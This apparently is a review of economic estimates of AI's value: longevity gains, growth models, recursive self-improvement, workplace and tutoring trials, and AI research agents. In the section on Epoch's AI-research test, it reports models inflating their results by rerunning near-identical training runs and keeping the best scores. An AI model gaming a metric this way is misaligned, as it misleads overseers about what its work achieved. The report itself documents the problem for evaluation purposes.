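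These totals depend heavily on the value of a statistical life. Murphy and Topel use $6.3 million, and doubling it would double every result. The surplus also depends on how willing people are to shift consumption between years, and on how poor they would have to be before life was no longer worth living. Economists have not measured either well. Across plausible values of the two, a year of the same man's life is worth from $169,000 to $731,000. Murphy and Topel chose a combination that fits their $6.3 million.

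Philipson and colleagues arrive at a much larger value for eliminating cancer deaths: $197 trillion between 2030 and 2064, after a ten-year decline. They value every year of life at $580,000, whatever the person's age:

339 million years × $580,000 ≈ $197 trillion.

Discounting reduces this to $125 trillion. An 80 percent reduction over 20 years would still be worth $134 trillion before discounting. They also calculate that spending $500 billion to $900 billion on a cure would return at least 570 percent a year. But they assume the money would produce the cure, and whether it would is the main uncertainty in any research programme.

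The best-known estimate for ageing comes from *All's well that ages well* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021). It estimates that slowing ageing enough to add one year to US life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion, and that adding ten years would be worth $367 trillion. A working paper of the same title (Ellison, Scott and Sinclair, 2021) sets out the model, which extends Murphy and Topel's and uses a value of a statistical life of $11.5 million. About four-fifths of each total goes to people already alive. At 2 percent interest, the ten-year gain is equivalent to $7.2 trillion a year, a third of US GDP in 2019.

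The model also compares slower ageing with other ways of improving health. The table shows how much a 40-year-old would pay for each additional year.

| Change | First extra year | Tenth extra year | Fall in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer life, health declining as now | $199,000 | $149,000 | 25% |
| Better health, same length of life | $430,000 | $332,000 | 23% |
| Slower ageing, with both gains | $334,000 | $286,000 | 14% |
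| Partial reversal of ageing at 65 | $229,000 | $217,000 | 5% |

The second row counts years of healthy life, and the others count years of life expectancy. A year of better health is worth more than an extra year at the end of life, when health is poor. Reversing ageing at 65 is worth less to a 40-year-old than slowing it, because the benefit is 25 years away.

Ellison and colleagues' estimate depends heavily on their assumption that ageing slows for everybody at once. They value a two-year gain at $75 trillion, whereas an earlier study by other economists valued a 2.2-year gain at $7.1 trillion. Their estimate falls to $21 trillion when it counts only people over 50 and uses the earlier study's discount rate and value of life. They attribute the remaining threefold gap to the earlier study's assumption that the improvement arrives gradually.

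Later work uses the same method and gets results of similar size. *International Gains to Achieving Healthy Longevity* (2023) values one more year of life expectancy at 4 to 5 percent of GDP a year across a range of countries. The original estimate of $38 trillion implies about 3.5 percent for the US, or $750 billion a year. Counting only economic output gives a smaller figure. According to Fitt Insider (2026), a report by Silver Linings Bio estimates that slowing ageing by one year would add $408 billion a year to US GDP.

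### Why cures are worth more together

Curing cancer and heart disease together adds 8.7 years by the rule above, while the gains from curing each alone add up to only 7.2. The extra 1.5 years go to people who would soon die of one disease if only the other were cured. As Murphy and Topel put it, progress against cancer is worth little to someone certain to die of a heart attack first.

They estimate that the fall in death rates between 1970 and 2000 raised the value of further progress by 18 percent, because more people were alive to benefit and people had become more likely to reach the ages at which new treatments would help them. The effect was largest for diseases of old age. The value of progress against heart disease rose by 22 percent, while the value of progress against homicide rose by only 7 percent.

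Ashwin, Ellison and Scott (2025), in *The Value of Healthy Longevity and Increasing Returns to Tackling Ageing*, find a stronger version of this effect. They sort 305 diseases and injuries into four groups by the ages at which they do most harm. For three of the groups, each further percentage point of disease removed is worth about the same as the last, or slightly less. For the fourth, diseases that become steadily more common with age, such as heart disease and dementia, each further point is worth more than the last. About half of this increase arises because these diseases both disable and kill, so preventing them gives people more years and better health to enjoy those years.

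This is consistent with the falling values in the table above, which are per year of life. Each extra year is worth slightly less than the one before, but each further percentage point of disease removed adds more years than the last. By the Gompertz rule, removing half of all deaths adds eight years, and removing half of the remaining deaths adds another eight. An AI that helped cure nearly all diseases would therefore be worth much more than the sum of separate estimates for each disease.

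Treatments that act on several diseases benefit in the same way. Ellison and colleagues estimate the value of metformin, a diabetes drug, if it prevented other diseases of old age to the extent that one study suggests. It would be worth $2.2 million to a 60-year-old who had started taking it at 50, compared with $841,000 for the complete eradication of cancer. But that study followed diabetic men with an average age of 75 and did not assign the drug at random, so healthier patients may have been more likely to take it. The calculation is better evidence for the value of preventing several diseases at once than for the value of metformin itself.

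### What the totals leave out

Several of the largest estimates exclude non-fatal illness. Philipson and colleagues count only deaths, as do Murphy and Topel in their main estimates. In a rough separate calculation, Murphy and Topel assume that people's health improved along with their death rates. A 55-year-old man in 2000 had the death rate of a 49-year-old in 1970, so they give him a 49-year-old's health as well. On this assumption, the value of the gain in quality of life peaks at $1 million for men in their late forties, about twice the peak value of the extra years of life. But health can worsen even as death rates fall. Ashwin and colleagues cite World Health Organization estimates that healthy life expectancy in the US fell by 1.4 years between 2000 and 2023, even though people were living longer.

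The estimates for future cures also leave out the cost of providing them. Murphy and Topel find that rising medical spending absorbed 36 percent of the value of the longer lives Americans gained between 1970 and 2000. The share was 17 percent in the 1970s but 49 percent in the 1990s. For women in the 1990s, the extra costs exceeded the value of the gains at every age after infancy. AI might make drugs cheaper to discover, but treatments tailored to each patient could still be expensive to make and deliver.

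The totals also don't show who gets the extra years. In Chile, falling cancer mortality added 1.18 years to the lives of men in the top socioeconomic group and almost nothing for men in the bottom one, according to *Trends in socioeconomic inequalities in life expectancy and lifespan variation in Chile*. In the US, Arias and colleagues report a life expectancy of 85.8 years for Asian Americans and 71.1 for American Indians and Alaska Natives. This 14.7-year gap is nearly twice the gain from halving every death rate in the country.

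The method gives more weight to the rich. In Murphy and Topel's model, the value of a year of life rises faster than income, so the same cure has a much lower estimated value in a poor country even if it saves as many lives. Their totals cover only Americans. A worldwide total calculated the same way would be larger, but most of it could come from the countries where people already live longest.

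## Economic models of growth with advanced AI

Besides longer lives, advanced AI could bring higher incomes. US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, a rate that doubles it every 35 years. In some economic models, AI barely changes that rate over the next decade, while in others growth reaches 30 percent a year, which would double incomes in under three years. The models share much of their mathematics, and their results differ mostly because they make different assumptions about which work AI can do and how much the remaining work limits total output.

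### Adding up savings on tasks

Acemoglu's estimate in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* treats the economy as a collection of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or answering a customer. When AI makes some tasks cheaper, a result called Hulten's theorem gives the gain for the whole economy:

rise in total factor productivity ≈ share of output from the tasks AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks.

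If a task accounts for 10 percent of output and AI makes it 20 percent cheaper, a country can produce the same output with about 2 percent less labour and capital. Acemoglu uses 4.6 percent of output and a cost saving of 14.4 percent, which gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over ten years.

Acemoglu's figures for the share of tasks affected and the cost saving per task both rest on evidence from early systems. Researchers had estimated that AI could help with tasks worth about 20 percent of output. Acemoglu assumed that using it would be profitable for only 23 percent of these within ten years, a ratio taken from a study of computer vision. The cost saving comes from two experiments, with writers who used ChatGPT and customer-support staff who used an earlier chatbot. They imply an average saving of 27 percent in labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of a task,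 so the saving on the total cost is only a little over half as large.

Acemoglu thought even this might be too generous, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have results that are easy to judge. In the April 2024 draft, he estimated the gain at 0.71 percent, or less than 0.55 percent after allowing for harder tasks. According to a post about *The simple macroeconomics of AI* on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, 0.71 percent over ten years is only 0.07 percent a year, whereas a gain of 0.71 percentage points would have been plausible.

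Better tools would raise both inputs to the formula. The table shows the formula's results if AI is cost-effective for every task it can help with, first with the same cost saving and then with a larger one.

| Case | Share of output | Cost saving | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| AI pays for all the tasks it can help with | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
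| The same, with a larger saving | 20% | 35% | 7% |

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, apply the same formula to the start of 2030. In the middle one of their three scenarios, AI affects 30 percent of the tasks that people do, firms use it 40 percent of the time on those tasks, and it cuts the cost by 36 percent each time. (The formula uses logarithms for large changes, which turns 36 percent into 0.45.) Labour accounts for 60 percent of output, so the gain is

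0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent.

That is five times Acemoglu's figure in roughly half the time. Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices in 2024 and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year. Over ten years that comes to about 7 percent, so economists who agree on the method still disagree by a factor of ten. Acemoglu kept the method in the version published in 2025, where he also warns that cost savings are not the same as welfare gains, as Ruan notes.

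The formula counts savings on tasks that people already do, so it misses whatever AI might help to discover. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that this leaves out the most important channel, and argues that productivity growth could double just from more fields of research coming to rely on computing. The economist Benjamin Jones likewise says in *AI in Research & Development* that research is arguably where AI will have its most important economic effect. Faster research could raise income every year, rather than only once, as a cheaper way of making shoes would.

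### How growth could accelerate

Economists describe research with an idea production function:

new ideas per year = ν × R^λ × A^φ

Here A is the stock of ideas, which determines how productive the economy is, R is research effort, and ν is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent φ shows how much existing ideas help people find new ones. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

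growth rate = ν × R^λ / A^(1 − φ).

If φ is less than 1, growth slows as ideas accumulate unless research effort keeps rising. This matches the record in industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more researchers.

A permanent 1 percent increase in research effort eventually raises the stock of ideas by λ/(1 − φ) percent. Korinek and colleagues put this figure at 0.35 percent, based on historical data. In their model, ideas make only labour more productive, and labour's share of output is 60 percent, so the same increase in research effort eventually raises total factor productivity by 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21 percent.

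The supply of human researchers depends on population. But if AI can do research, a country can increase its research effort by building more computers, so research effort can grow along with output. A simple model can describe this feedback loop. Suppose that a share h of output still depends on human labour and that the number of workers is constant.

1. Ideas improve enough to raise total factor productivity by 1 percent. Firms invest part of the extra income in machines, and output ends up 1/h percent higher.
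2. Spending on research rises in line with output, so research effort also rises by 1/h percent.
3. The extra effort eventually raises productivity by another 0.21/h percent.

Growth accelerates if 0.21/h is greater than 1, because each round then adds more than the one before. More generally, the condition is

λ / (1 − φ) > h.

With h at today's 0.6, each round is 0.35 times as large as the last, so the effect dies out. The loop sustains itself once h falls below about 0.21. On these numbers, even if AI took over all research, it would also have to replace most of the labour that goes into goods and services, including building computers and power stations, for the loop to sustain itself.

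Even a strong feedback loop takes time to add to the stock of ideas. In the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, research effort in 2030 is about a third higher than it would be without AI. That would eventually add 10 percent to the stock of ideas, but adds only 0.6 percent by 2030. They call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound, because their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

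### Models with growth of 30 percent a year

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled the effects of AI automating the production of both goods and ideas. They found that bottlenecks could keep growth modest, but that full automation of both could make it explosive. In the extreme case, the equations give infinite income within a finite time. This is impossible in a real economy, so the result is better read as a sign that growth would speed up until something outside the model stopped it.

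The number of workers normally limits growth, because people can build more machines but cannot quickly add more workers. With the same ideas, doubling both workers and machines doubles output. If the larger workforce also finds new ideas, output more than doubles, an effect called increasing returns. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) shows that standard models of research-driven growth predict faster-than-exponential growth once AI can substitute for workers. It finds that explosive growth is possible even without increasing returns. It also notes that economists who stress the role of institutions would be less confident that more labour alone could cause an explosion. A review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, revised in 2026, likewise finds that extensive automation can change the whole pattern of growth, but only under some conditions.

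*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) weighs the growth that advanced AI could bring against the risk of extinction. In its model, if AI and robots do all the work, output can grow as fast as the stock of computers and robots, but no faster. The paper estimates this rate at 20 to 30 percent a year, in line with the past growth of computing. The estimate assumes enough energy and other hardware to go with the computers. A shortage of electricity would lower the figure, and a breakthrough in fusion power might raise it.

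A 2021 report by the researcher Tom Davidson made economic growth of 30 percent a year a common benchmark. For much of history, more ideas made it possible to feed more people, who then had more ideas. Davidson argued that AI could restart this process, with AI systems in place of people. According to *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), he judged that there was a more than 30 percent chance that human-level AI would arrive in time for growth to reach 30 percent a year by 2100. The chance of the growth itself is lower, since human-level AI might arrive in time and still not produce it.

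### Automating AI research

The research most likely to speed up first is research on AI itself. Better AI systems could find better algorithms, which would make the next systems better still, a process called recursive self-improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when it would be self-sustaining, meaning that AI would keep improving faster and faster even if the number of researchers and chips stayed the same. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

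return to research × r × 6.5 > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. The 6.5 is the number of points that AI systems gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. The remaining number, r, is the proportional increase in research effort when an AI system improves by one point. It has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

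Cunningham and colleagues estimate r from a survey of Anthropic's engineers, who said that the company's models made them four times as productive. The models had improved by 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. Since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent. That is below the threshold, and the engineers probably overestimated the benefit. But the gain from each point seems to be rising.

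The threshold is just as uncertain. In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. The return to research would then be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 percent, below the estimated 9 percent. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to it is lower and the threshold higher.

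AI research can have bottlenecks too. If training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, cutting the computing power for one of them to almost zero only about doubles efficiency. A shortage of chips for experiments could slow research in the same way.

Faster AI progress might not mean faster economic growth either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad abilities that most jobs require. AI systems could improve quickly at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but slowly at work that is harder to judge.

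The economy could also strengthen the loop, because AI companies spend their revenue on more chips, which lead to better models and more revenue. In *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues show how to combine such loops. Loops that would each die out alone can sustain themselves together. For example, strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 add up to 1.1, just above the threshold of 1.

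### Weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) agrees that automating intelligence could make growth accelerate but expects "weak links" to slow it. A weak link is a task that the rest of production cannot do without. The space shuttle Challenger had some of the most advanced technology of its time, but it exploded in 1986 because cold had made a rubber seal brittle. Similarly, a desktop computer has about 100 million times as much computing power as the best machines of the early 1970s, but because somebody still has to decide what to compute, its owner is not 100 million times as productive.

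The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If it is above 1, people can largely do without the scarce task. Below 1, every task is essential. At one half, the arithmetic is simple. Suppose that a task accounts for a share s of output and AI provides x times as much of it, while the amount of every other task stays the same. Output relative to today, Y, is then given by

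1/Y = s/x + (1 − s).

As x becomes infinitely large, s/x shrinks to zero and output rises only to 1/(1 − s) times its present level. Software is about 2 percent of the US economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 percent. A task with a 30 percent share would raise it by 43 percent, because 1/0.7 = 1.43. For any elasticity σ below 1, output rises to

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)) times its present level.

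| Share of output that AI makes unlimited | Output at elasticity 0.5 | Output at elasticity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.005 times |
| 30% | 1.43 times | 1.09 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.19 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1.8 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 3.2 times |

Jones calculates that replacing all cognitive labour would raise GDP by 19 percent, according to *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on Conversable Economist, a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay. Cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs, so this matches the table's column for an elasticity of 0.2. At an elasticity of 0.5, output would double.

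The formula also assumes that no workers or machines move to the remaining tasks. If AI took over 30 percent of the work and all the workers and machines doing it switched to the rest, the remaining tasks would have 1.43 times as many inputs. At an elasticity of 0.5, output would rise to 1.43 × 1.43 = 2.04 times its present level. Switching takes time, and few software engineers could soon work as electricians. But this reallocation helps to explain why the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, one of whom is Jones, shows a larger gain from less automation. In that scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work in 2030, and GDP is 32 percent higher than without AI. Displaced workers look for other jobs, firms add machines, and the elasticity is 0.5.

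Jones and Tonetti test the weak-link idea against US data. They estimate that 87 percent of productivity growth in private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had kept improving but had never taken over new tasks. Improving machines at tasks they already do soon runs into weak links, so most growth comes from automating more tasks.

They then project two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060, though this explosion comes only when the last weak links disappear. Jones writes in a set of slides that growth could "explode — but slowly". *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the projections had output just 4 percent higher by 2040 and an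 explosion that might be detectable some time after 2100.

One problem with the projections is their data. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks had been automated in each year, a step they call "heroic". The elasticity is also uncertain. Korinek and colleagues note that estimates range from below 1 to above 1, and Jones and Tonetti use a value below 0.5.

The more basic objection is about how soon AI will take over the remaining tasks. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor notes that growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in the fastest scenario that Jones and Tonetti consider, but expects earlier automation to raise it to at least 30 percent. Past machines each did a limited set of tasks, so history is weak evidence about a system that could learn nearly all of them. In the table, at an elasticity of one half, automating 99 percent of output instead of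 90 percent raises the gain from tenfold to a hundredfold. Weak links therefore make growth depend mostly on the last tasks to be automated, which may include physical work and decisions that people want other people to make.

### The pace of adoption

Even a task that AI can do well stays a bottleneck until people let AI do it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They still call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. Like Cunningham and colleagues, they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

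Their position differs from the weak-links argument because slow adoption delays gains that are already possible, while weak links limit what AI can add even after everyone has adopted it. Under the formula of Korinek and colleagues, the productivity gain by 2030 would fall from 3.2 to 0.8 percent if firms used the same AI 10 percent of the time on the tasks it affects, instead of 40 percent.

Electricity is the usual precedent for a long delay between a new technology and its economic benefits. Edison was experimenting with electric lighting in the 1870s, but American factories did not finish switching to electric power until the 1940s, as Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate. The full benefit came only after owners redesigned their factories around electric motors. Such investments can make a new technology look unproductive at first, because firms bear the costs years before they see the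 gains. Politics can add to the delay. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

AI may spread faster than electricity did, because a firm can subscribe to it without rebuilding anything, and AI could help firms reorganise their work around it. But a hospital that gets a diagnosis in seconds still needs doctors who trust it and rules about who is liable for mistakes. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give no growth rate, and their view is compatible with very large gains that arrive over decades.

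### What separates the models

| Model | Assumption that separates it | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| *The simple macroeconomics of AI* | AI cuts costs on 4.6% of output and does not speed up research | About 0.07 points of productivity a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | Same method, higher inputs | About 0.7 points of productivity a year |
| Korinek and colleagues | AI does cognitive but not physical tasks | GDP 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher by 2030; growth of 15% a year in the extreme case |
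| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern | Weak links disappear slowly | 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry pattern | All tasks automate as fast as computing | 13% a year by 2040, without limit around 2060 |
| Growiec and Prettner | Machines do all the work | 20–30% a year |
| Aghion, Jones and Jones, full automation | AI produces all goods and all ideas | Rises without limit |
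| Cunningham and colleagues | One point of capability adds at least 15% to research effort | AI progress accelerates; no figure for GDP |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | Organisations change more slowly than AI does | No figure |

Economists can test the low estimates against productivity statistics, but not quickly. Total factor productivity normally grows by about 1 percent a year, and an extra 0.07 percentage points would be too small to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year variation. If AI added 0.7 points a year for several years, that would show that Acemoglu's inputs were too low.

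Labour's share of income would help to distinguish explosive growth from growth held back by weak links. If weak links dominate, people keep earning a large part of national income, because the tasks they still do become the scarce ones. Explosive growth requires the share of output that depends on labour to fall to about a fifth in the simple model above. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030. A falling labour share is evidence of explosive growth only if growth rises at the same time, since machines that are only slightly cheaper than workers can reduce labour's share without adding much to output.

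The most informative evidence on recursive self-improvement would come from inside AI companies. They could give a newer model to randomly chosen research teams, hold computing power and staff constant, and measure how much faster those teams improve their algorithms. If the other two numbers are right, a gain of more than 15 percent per point of capability would suggest that self-improvement can sustain itself.

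Slow adoption and weak links are harder to tell apart, because both would lead to disappointing growth from impressive AI. One way to distinguish them is to compare established companies with new rivals in the same business that have organised all their work around AI from the start, and so have no old habits to change. If the new companies produce several times as much per worker, slow adoption is the main obstacle. If they produce only slightly more, the main obstacle is probably weak links.

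## Experiments and statistics on work and research

Growth models depend on an estimate of how much AI speeds up work. Researchers have measured this for AI systems already in use, most reliably by randomly assigning who gets the AI. The results range from large gains to losses, and little of the gain has yet appeared in national statistics.

### Trials in offices

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases, and let a random half of them use ChatGPT. Those who had it took 40 percent less time, and graders rated the quality of their work 18 percent higher. The tasks suited a chatbot well because each took about half an hour and required no knowledge of a particular company.

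Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied real work. They followed 5,172 customer-support agents whose company gave them, group by group, a chatbot that suggested replies. On average, agents with the tool resolved 15 percent more problems an hour. The least experienced gained about 30 percent and the most experienced hardly anything, probably because the chatbot passed on what the best agents already knew. The company didn't choose the groups at random, so the economists compared agents who had the tool with others who were still waiting for it. (Acemoglu's low forecast uses the savings from these two studies.)

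The largest randomised trials in offices covered 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company. Cui, Demirer and colleagues found that developers with an AI coding assistant completed 26 percent more tasks, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 6 to 46 percent. They measured completed tasks by counting the batches of code that developers submitted, and that number can rise without users getting more or better software.

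### Experienced developers

In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial that gave the opposite result. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR randomly allowed or barred the use of AI for each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

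The developers knew their projects so well that they could learn little from AI. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions and had to read the rest before rejecting them. The difference between what the developers believed and what was measured is a reason for caution about every survey in which workers estimate their own gains, including the survey of Anthropic's engineers used in some estimates of recursive self-improvement.

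A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) found that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the ten developers who had been in the first trial, and 4 percent less for the newcomers. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers even these results unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said that they had kept back some tasks. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. If one task in ten was like that and AI saved 4 percent on the others, the average saving per task would be

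0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 90% = 12.6%,

about three times what the trial would show. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to put up with the tasks they disliked.

Researchers can avoid the problem by giving everybody AI but varying the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast. That is a large gain from one change of model, but it was measured against an earlier AI, on a single task where a computer can time the result, so it can't be compared directly with the 19 percent slowdown.

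Speed is also different from value. In a May survey, METR (2026) asked about both, defining value as what a worker, their team or its leaders would find valuable. A developer might use AI to build a tool in one hour instead of ten, but gain little value if they would not have bothered to build it by hand.

Faster coding speeds up research only in part, because researchers do other things too. In a model from July, METR (2026) calculates the increase in a researcher's total output as

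U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1)),

where β is the share of time that the researcher spent on coding before AI, g is how many times faster coding becomes, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. The researcher is free to divide their time differently once AI arrives. If coding took half the time and becomes four times as fast, output rises 1.6 times when σ is close to zero, 1.8 times at one half, and 2.5 times at two. METR tests a range of values because nobody knows which is right for AI research.

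### Tutoring

Three randomised trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 had mixed results. In Sierra Leone, teachers led lessons with Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reports that mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. That gain would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Stronger students gained most, so the tutor may have widened the gaps within classes. An independent replication would be useful because Google also makes the tutor.

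Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khan Academy, an online learning service, with an added AI tutor in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. They found only small gains, similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor. Students seldom used the tutor, so the trial is better evidence about whether children will choose to use one than about how much they would learn if they did.

Liu and colleagues (2026) found a negative effect at a US university. In courses taught by 30 instructors, sections with access to an AI tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than other sections of the same course, which would move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. This may be because students let the tutor do work they would otherwise have learned from.

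The three trials differed in their tutors, subjects and students' ages, so they can't show why their results differed. But the one clear gain came where a teacher organised the use of the tutor. An average of the three results would poorly predict the effect in any particular school.

### AI systems as researchers

For growth and medicine, the most important question is how much research AI can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, finish the work that researchers at the company give them. In October, the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the figure for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35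 percent. Success also varied with the type of work, with rates of 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents. The figures understate the improvement if researchers now hand over harder tasks of the same length, and overstate it if they have learned to pick tasks that suit the agents.

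Completed tasks are also only part of research. An earlier edition from September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reported that each researcher was running more experiments than at any time since January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown. People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and agents did very little high-level planning. In November, the median researcher said they would give up 40 percent of their team's staff to keep the agents. Taken literally, 60 people with agents are worth at least 100 without, or about 1.7 times as much per person. But the question was hypothetical, and METR's first trial showed that such impressions can be far from the truth.

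*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether AI could make a discovery from start to finish. Epoch asked two models to invent a new way of training AI, and compared their work with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method recently invented by humans in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper about that method. Each had 3,000 hours of time on AI chips and no internet access.

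On a generous reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. But its method made training much slower, and adjusting for this lowered the figure to 15 percent. The improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 made no real improvement.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If ten runs differ only by chance, the best will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above a typical run, so a useless method can appear to improve results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Researchers therefore had to check every result, which took some of the time the AI might have saved.

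Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in their training data but still failed to match it. This suggests that the models struggled both to think of a good idea and to carry one out. CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton, had a similar result. Its agents did all the engineering for two research questions that people had already answered in unpublished papers, but the papers' authors rejected what the agents wrote. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) discusses this result. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

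### Mathematics and the value of a quick check

AI has gone much further in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude and guided the approach until, in words quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day. A version posted five days after the first was about 220 times shorter, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both with separate computer checks.

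In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Live Science, about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, which comes to roughly 100 years of continuous work by one agent. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes how much of the credit belongs to OpenAI. In a smaller result, reported by The Decoder, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania took 90 minutes with GPT-5.6 Sol to disprove a 30-year-old conjecture about false discovery rates. These rates matter to researchers who scan thousands of genes for links to disease.

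Fields like mathematics moved first largely because a computer can tell a right answer from a wrong one. This helps in training, since developers can let a model attempt millions of problems and reinforce whatever led to correct answers, without paying an expert to mark each one. It also makes failure cheap. Suppose that an AI has a 1 percent chance of proving a theorem on each attempt and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is

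1 − 0.99^500 = 99.3 percent.

A proof checker then picks out the correct proofs. Without one, a mathematician would have to read 500 convincing arguments to find about five correct ones.

Epoch's task was in between. A computer could score each training method, but each score took many hours of computing and contained random noise, so a chance improvement across repeated runs could be mistaken for progress.

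When there is no existing way to check an AI's work, people can sometimes build one, as they have for scientific software. In July, OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026) described scientists using agents to modernise programs for genomics and other fields. One rewritten statistics package ran two to twenty times as fast as the original. Philip Ewels, who led another of the projects, calls agents "confidently wrong in ways that are easy to miss", according to The Decoder. Ewels built a separate set of tests and never let the models judge their own accuracy.

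Some results in medicine can also be checked quickly. A laboratory can test whether a designed protein binds to its target, and a computer can test a faster program for reading genomes against the old one. AI could improve at these tasks almost as quickly as it has at mathematics. But testing whether a drug makes patients better requires a trial in people. Researchers cannot give 500 candidate drugs to patients and keep the one that works, and a trial that takes three years gives a model very little to learn from.

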